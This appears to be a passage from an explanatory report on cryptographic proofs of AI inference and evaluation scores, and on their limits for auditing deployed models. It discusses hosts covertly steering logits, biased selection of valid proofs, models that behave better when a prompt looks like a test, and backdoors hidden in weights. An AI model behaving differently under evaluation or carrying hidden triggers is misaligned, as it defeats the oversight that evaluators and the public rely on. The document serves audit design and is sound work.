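| Openings of a record (Baser and colleagues) | The record is unchanged, and large deviations are unlikely | A random choice made after the commitment, and a trusted setup | No GPU | About 1% for the host |
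| Audits of random requests (Guo and colleagues) | Frequent substitution is unlikely | A host that can't recognise the auditor and, in the prototype, the chip's manufacturer | Its own test requests, no weights | At most 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times inference time per audit |
| Disputes between two hosts (Anchuri and colleagues) | If the replies differ, the referee identifies the correct one | At least one honest host, and identical arithmetic | The weights for one step | At least two full runs |
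| Attested hardware (Anthropic) | The expected program was running on the machine | The chip's manufacturer and the operators of the machines | A signature check | About 20% on an H100 |

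## What verified outputs show about a model's behaviour

People who want to use proofs of inference in audits usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. An evaluator tested a model whose weights a published commitment fixes, and the model rarely gave harmful replies.
2. A service proves that its replies come from the weights behind the same commitment.
3. Therefore the service rarely gives harmful replies.

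Proofs can establish the second premise for the replies they cover. But the conclusion also requires that the evaluator and the host run the same version of the model under the same conditions, and that the test prompts resemble users' requests.

An evaluator who tests a model through the host's API may not be testing the advertised model. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch article, mentions that a company could secretly answer with a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures. The evaluator therefore needs proofs during the test as well as afterwards. An evaluator who downloads the weights and runs the test privately doesn't have this problem.

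### Testing the version that the proofs cover

Suppose an evaluator tested the BF16 release of Qwen3-32B, while the host serves and proves the integer version. The test and the proof then apply to different functions. The two versions' overall scores on the GSM8K maths problems are less than two points apart, but Solberg found that their results differed on 85 of the 1,319 problems. The BF16 version solved 54 that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the BF16 version missed. Two versions could likewise refuse the same share of dangerous requests without refusing the same ones. An evaluator who finds a prompt that gets past one version's refusals has to try it on the other to know whether it works there.

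A change in style can also turn into a change in score. The integer version, which rambled far more often than the original on these problems, got 89.2% of its rambling answers right and 94.2% of its direct ones. If it had rambled in only 7% of its answers, like the original, with the same accuracy in each style, it would have scored about 93.9%, the same as the original. The integer version therefore seems to have lost points mainly because it rambled more often. (This is a rough calculation, because harder problems may cause more rambling.)

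Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing the integer version itself. For an open-weight model, they can do this with Solberg's serving engine, without making any proofs. Results for the original are still a reasonable first guess, but Solberg says that anyone who deploys the integer version must report how its accuracy compares with the original's. An evaluation report should also list h_circ, the digest of the constants, along with the weight commitment, because the calibration experiments showed that changing the constants alone can move an exam score by three points.

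### Steering, filters and tools around the model

The right version of a model can still behave differently under different settings. Solberg let the Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens per maths problem because their answers rambled past the 256 tokens allowed for Qwen2.5. With the lower limit, the score would mostly have measured how often each version rambled. A service that cuts answers off early could also perform worse than its evaluation suggests. Sable's statement includes the maximum length and the temperature, so a client can check that the host used the evaluator's settings.

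Users have a harder time noticing changes that a host makes while the model is running. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, examines hosts that leave the weights alone and steer the output instead. Suppose a user asks for a good accounting program, and the model's probabilities for the next token are 50% for "Alder", 30% for "Birch" and 20% for "Cedar". Birch's maker pays the host to raise its share to 60%, with 25% for Alder and 15% for Cedar. The host adds to each logit the number

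ln(Q/P),

where P is the model's probability and Q is the one the host wants. This lowers Alder's logit by 0.69, raises Birch's by 0.69 and lowers Cedar's by 0.29. Softmax then gives exactly the desired probabilities.

A host could produce the same probabilities by fine-tuning the model to prefer Birch. Camargo proves this for any probabilities the host might want, provided the original model gives every wanted token some chance. Both services would give identical replies equally often, so an auditor can't tell from replies alone, however many they collect, whether the preference comes from the weights or from the added numbers. They would need further evidence, such as access to the host's machines. Camargo shows what a host could do but doesn't present evidence that any company does it.

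An exact proof can distinguish the two cases. In Sable, the seed selects a point between 0 and 1. Without steering, the output is "Alder" if the point is below 0.5 and "Birch" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Steering moves these boundaries to 0.25 and 0.85. If the point falls between 0.25 and 0.5, or between 0.8 and 0.85, the steered service outputs "Birch" where the unsteered rule gives another name, so the proof fails. This happens 30% of the time. In the other 70%, steering doesn't change this token.

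| What the host changes | What happens to an exact proof such as Sable's |
| --- | --- |
| The weights | It fails against the published commitment |
| A hidden system prompt | It fails when the client checks its own token sequence |
| Documents retrieved for the prompt | It verifies if the client has the full text, whether or not the documents are accurate |
| Numbers added inside the model (activation steering) | It fails, provided the client got the constants from the registry |
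| The logits | It fails whenever the change alters a token |
| Temperature or maximum length | It fails against the agreed policy |
| A filter that replaces the reply with a standard refusal | The replacement text has no valid proof |
| A router that sends some requests to another model | Those replies have no valid proof |
| Software that acts on the reply | The proof doesn't cover it |

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values to push its replies in some direction. According to Camargo, this leaves nothing in the prompt for a user to find. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5, a host that supplied the constants could hide such numbers in the attention biases.

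A check that allows some tolerance offers less protection. In the example, the logit of "Alder" is about 0.51 higher than that of "Birch". If the check accepts any token within one logit unit of the top, the host can recommend Birch to every user and every proof will still pass.

Exact proofs also rule out some legitimate changes. Camargo uses watermarking as an example of steering that companies already know how to do at scale. A watermark slightly favours certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Sable would reject the altered tokens, so a host that wants to watermark its replies would have to include the watermarking rule in the function it proves.

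If the evaluator tested the model alone and the host adds a filter, users will see fewer harmful replies than the test predicts. They will see more if the evaluator tested the service with its filter and the host later switches the filter off, even though all of the proofs will still verify. Proofs do help an auditor tell the model's refusals from the filter's, because a certified refusal must have come from the model.

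The problem is greater for agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or running code. A proof can certify the text of a model's command to send an email, but the surrounding program controls whether the email is sent immediately or only after the user gives permission. If the host removes that permission step after an evaluator has tested the agent, the weights and every certified reply could still be the same.

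### What a single certified reply establishes

A certificate establishes that a reply follows from particular weights and a particular input. If the reply says that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't, the proof still verifies. Ticong also notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task still need separate evaluation after a successful identity check.

A certified reply can refute a claim that a model never does something. If a developer says its model never gives instructions for making a certain poison, one certified counterexample is enough, and the developer can't blame another model or an edited screenshot. But the reader needs to see the whole prompt, because the user might have asked the model to repeat a text that already contained the instructions. A single reply can't show that the model never gives such instructions.

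Proposals to use certificates as endorsements have the same problem. UA.News reports that a company could use a certificate to show that a model approved its business plan, or that an advanced cybersecurity model checked its software for vulnerabilities. But the business plan prompt might have asked the model to list the plan's strengths and then write "approved". In the software case, the certificate establishes that the model wrote "no vulnerabilities found", but the model may have missed some.

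A proof also doesn't show why the model gave a reply. If a recommendation is biased, an exact proof rules out hidden steering, leaving the weights and the visible prompt as possible sources. An auditor can change the prompt to see whether the bias remains. If it does, it could come from the original training text, later fine-tuning or training on people's preferences, and the auditor can't tell which from the proof. With an open-weight model, the auditor can compare the released version with the one from before fine-tuning, if the developer published both.

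Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A proof that covers this text shows that the model wrote it, but the stated reasons may differ from what led the model to its answer.

### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection, obtains a certified reply to each, and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is

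(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The probability of seeing no violations in 3,000 replies falls to 5% when the violation rate p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. In general, n replies without a violation give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

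The certificates establish which model the auditor measured, but they don't affect this calculation. Without them, the same 3,000 replies would still give a bound of 0.1%, which would apply to whatever the host was running during the test.

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A service that answers a million requests a day could have up to 1,000 violations a day without contradicting the audit. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million replies. At Sable's price for 4,096-token requests, proofs for 3,000 replies would cost about $190 and take 77 GPU-hours, while proofs for three million would cost about $190,000 and take nearly nine GPU-years. With an open-weight model, the auditor can save most of this money and GPU time by running the test privately and using proofs only to check what the service runs.

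When the evaluator tests the model privately, the identity check also limits what can be concluded about the service. Suppose the private test shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the model's replies are harmful, and 300 randomly chosen replies from the service all verify. Then, also with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the service's replies came from another source, but all of those could be harmful. The combined bound is therefore about 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence. For the identity check to add no more than 0.1%, it has to cover 3,000 replies, as many as the behaviour test.

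The bound also depends on how the auditor collects and grades the replies. If the grader notices only 80% of violations, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 templates, and every variation of a template gets the same kind of reply, the auditor effectively has 30 results and a bound of about 10%. Certificates don't help detect either problem, because the replies are genuine in both cases.

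A model with a low average failure rate can also have a high rate on a rare subject. If one request in 10,000 concerns a particular political scandal, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 random prompts will mention it. The model could answer every question about the scandal falsely and still pass. An auditor who cares about a specific subject should draw a separate sample of prompts about it. Random prompts are also a poor guide to how the model responds to attackers, who search for inputs that make it misbehave.

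### Misleading selections of valid proofs

A host can mislead readers without forging anything. Suppose its model breaks a safety rule in 10% of replies. The host generates about 3,330 certified replies, discards the 330 or so violations, and publishes the other 3,000. A reader who applies the formula above concludes that the violation rate is below 0.1%, a bound 100 times lower than the true rate.

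Critics of a model can search for a bad reply and prove that the model produced it. If a model gives an offensive answer to a question once in 1,000 tries, a critic who tries 5,000 nonces has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one. With an open-weight model, the critic can run the integer version on their own GPU and make a proof only for the reply they want to publish. The proof would be valid, but readers might take a rare reply for a typical one. A company can also repeat a question about its business plan until it gets a reply that endorses the plan.

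To prevent this, the auditor has to settle the selection before seeing any replies. A workable procedure would be:

1. The auditor writes down the list of prompts, the grading rule and the decoding settings, and publishes a hash of them together with a secret random string.
2. After that, an independent party publishes a random number. The nonce for each request is the hash of this number and the request's position in the list, so neither the auditor nor the host can choose it.
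3. The host returns a reply and a proof for every prompt.
4. The auditor reveals the list and publishes all the results, including requests that got no reply or no valid proof.

Readers can then check that the number of proofs matches the number of prompts and that each proof has the expected prompt and nonce. They should count missing replies as violations, because the host may have withheld them on purpose. If 30 of the 3,000 replies are missing and the rest show no violations, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.4%. The auditor also has to announce every audit in a public log, because otherwise they could run ten and reveal only the best result.

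The hash hides the prompts only until the test, when the host reads them all, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. An evaluation of Google's Gemini avoided exposing the prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sent encrypted prompts to a protected area of Google's hardware, where they were run with code both sides had approved. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results, so Google never saw the prompts, and the model's weights stayed hidden from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned nothing from the evaluation about how Gemini behaves.

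### When a prompt looks like a test

The same weights can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use because the output depends on the input. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as a multiple-choice format, invented company names or a scenario that makes wrongdoing suspiciously easy. If a model learned in training to be more careful when they are present, it will do better in the test than in ordinary use. Developers have reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test.

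A model may break fewer rules when a request looks like a test, but a host that recognises test prompts and sends them to a better model can produce the same pattern. Certificates let an auditor rule out this kind of switching. Suppose the auditor writes 3,000 requests in the style of an exam and rewrites each in everyday language. All 6,000 replies carry proofs for the same commitment and settings. The exam versions produce no violations and the everyday versions produce twelve. If the style made no difference, each violation would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of all twelve falling in the everyday group would be 1 in 4,096. The auditor can therefore conclude that the wording changed the model's behaviour.

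This comparison doesn't show that the model was responding to signs of a test, because the everyday versions may also have been less clear or left out a word that usually triggers a refusal. The auditor could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Finding no difference would also be weak evidence, because both sets might contain signs of a test that the auditor overlooked.

Real conversations don't have the artificial wording of test prompts. Users could give an auditor certified replies from their ordinary use of a service, although people who volunteer their conversations may not be typical. The auditor could instead sample requests at random from the host's records, but would need the users' permission or a way to grade the replies without reading them.

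In the extreme case, a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A certificate does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer published them, because the harmless and triggered replies both come from the committed weights and therefore both verify.

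### Proving an evaluation score

Some researchers want to prove the result of an evaluation directly, so that readers don't have to check thousands of replies. In 2024 a group demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results for a range of neural networks and other models. They also proposed challenges to check whether a service later used the evaluated weights.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to language models with secret weights. Their protocol has five steps:

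1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the model on these texts, calculates the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the acceptable range.

The developer has to commit before seeing the texts. Otherwise, it could train the model to do well on them. This protection works only if the texts are new, because a developer could have trained on a public benchmark before committing.

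The standard formula adds up −ln p over the tokens of a text, the same sum that perplexity is based on. Suppose the model answers a dangerous request, and the auditor wants to know how likely it is to write "I can't help". If the three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is

−ln(0.8 · 0.5 · 0.9) = −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02.

With other formulas, the auditor can test for unequal treatment by comparing the scores on texts about two groups of people. An unusually low total on one document suggests that the model memorised it during training.

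These scores measure the probability of given texts, not the rate of harmful replies. A model that begins "I can't help" with a probability of 36% may refuse with different wording the rest of the time, or it may comply. To find out, the auditor has to have the model generate replies and then grade them. Liang and colleagues also allow a scoring formula based on the model's logits, but the prover has to be able to express it as equations, which is difficult for a judgement such as whether a reply would help someone make a weapon.

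The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, which would take far more computation to prove. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Because the proof leaves out training, the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasted. Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes under half a second at a length of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of individual operations and cover only the main ones, so a complete proof could take longer.

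A proved score is most useful when the weights are secret, because anyone who doubts an open-weight model's score can run the test again. Either way, the score applies to the weights in the developer's commitment, and someone still has to show that the service uses those weights. Liang and colleagues prove the score of an integer copy of the model, prepared differently from Sable's or FlashProve's. The commitments would therefore differ even if all three copies came from the same checkpoint, and a customer couldn't match them without help from someone who has the weights.

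### Who wants these audits

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference before it released FlashProve. Provable inference is a technique for signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. Infobae lists four uses Anthropic has in mind. Independent evaluators could confirm that they tested the model the public gets. Operators could detect a compromised server. Companies could prove that a particular model carried out a security analysis, and regulators could require services to run only approved models. Clubic, a French technology site, quotes Anthropic as saying that evaluators need this assurance before and after a model goes into service.

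Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that limit how fast companies develop AI. According to UA.News, however, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026. According to the workshop report, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented ways to run an evaluation that hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer, as in AVERI's test of Gemini.

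Governments might need similar evidence to enforce an agreement with each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test future models to see how much they would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests found too much risk, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely. To check compliance, inspectors would have to verify that the declared models and outputs were genuine and that the evaluation results were correct. Proofs of inference and of scores could help with both.

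Inspectors would also have to account for all use of known data centres and look for hidden ones. A country could prove every reply of its declared services and run a forbidden model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore combine several sources of evidence, including security features in chips, devices that monitor data centres, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They add that verified compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule reduces the risk it was written for. A model could score below the limit on a weapons test that leaves out the most dangerous kind of help. (The report is a working paper without formal peer review.)

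*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that passes between machines and having inspectors later check random samples by repeating the computation on isolated computers. Zero-knowledge proofs could be used instead if they mature and become the better choice. The design could also restrict a data centre to approved models and approved surrounding software. This would address part of the problem with agents, which a proof of the model's replies does not address.

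A failed check could have serious consequences between rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, and it would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. Integer arithmetic would rule out harmless rounding differences as a cause, but inspectors would still need an agreed procedure for handling the other causes, such as repeating the computation on a different machine.

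According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposes that developers also publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. A developer can meet these publication duties without proving which model its service runs. Requiring FlashProve of everyone would also be hard at present, because it works only with mixture-of-experts models and short texts.

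A system card could make proofs more useful by listing the commitment and constants of the tested version, so that customers could compare them with the proofs they receive. The card would also have to list the settings, filters and tools used in the tests, because these can account for most of the differences between a test and a live service without any change to the weights.
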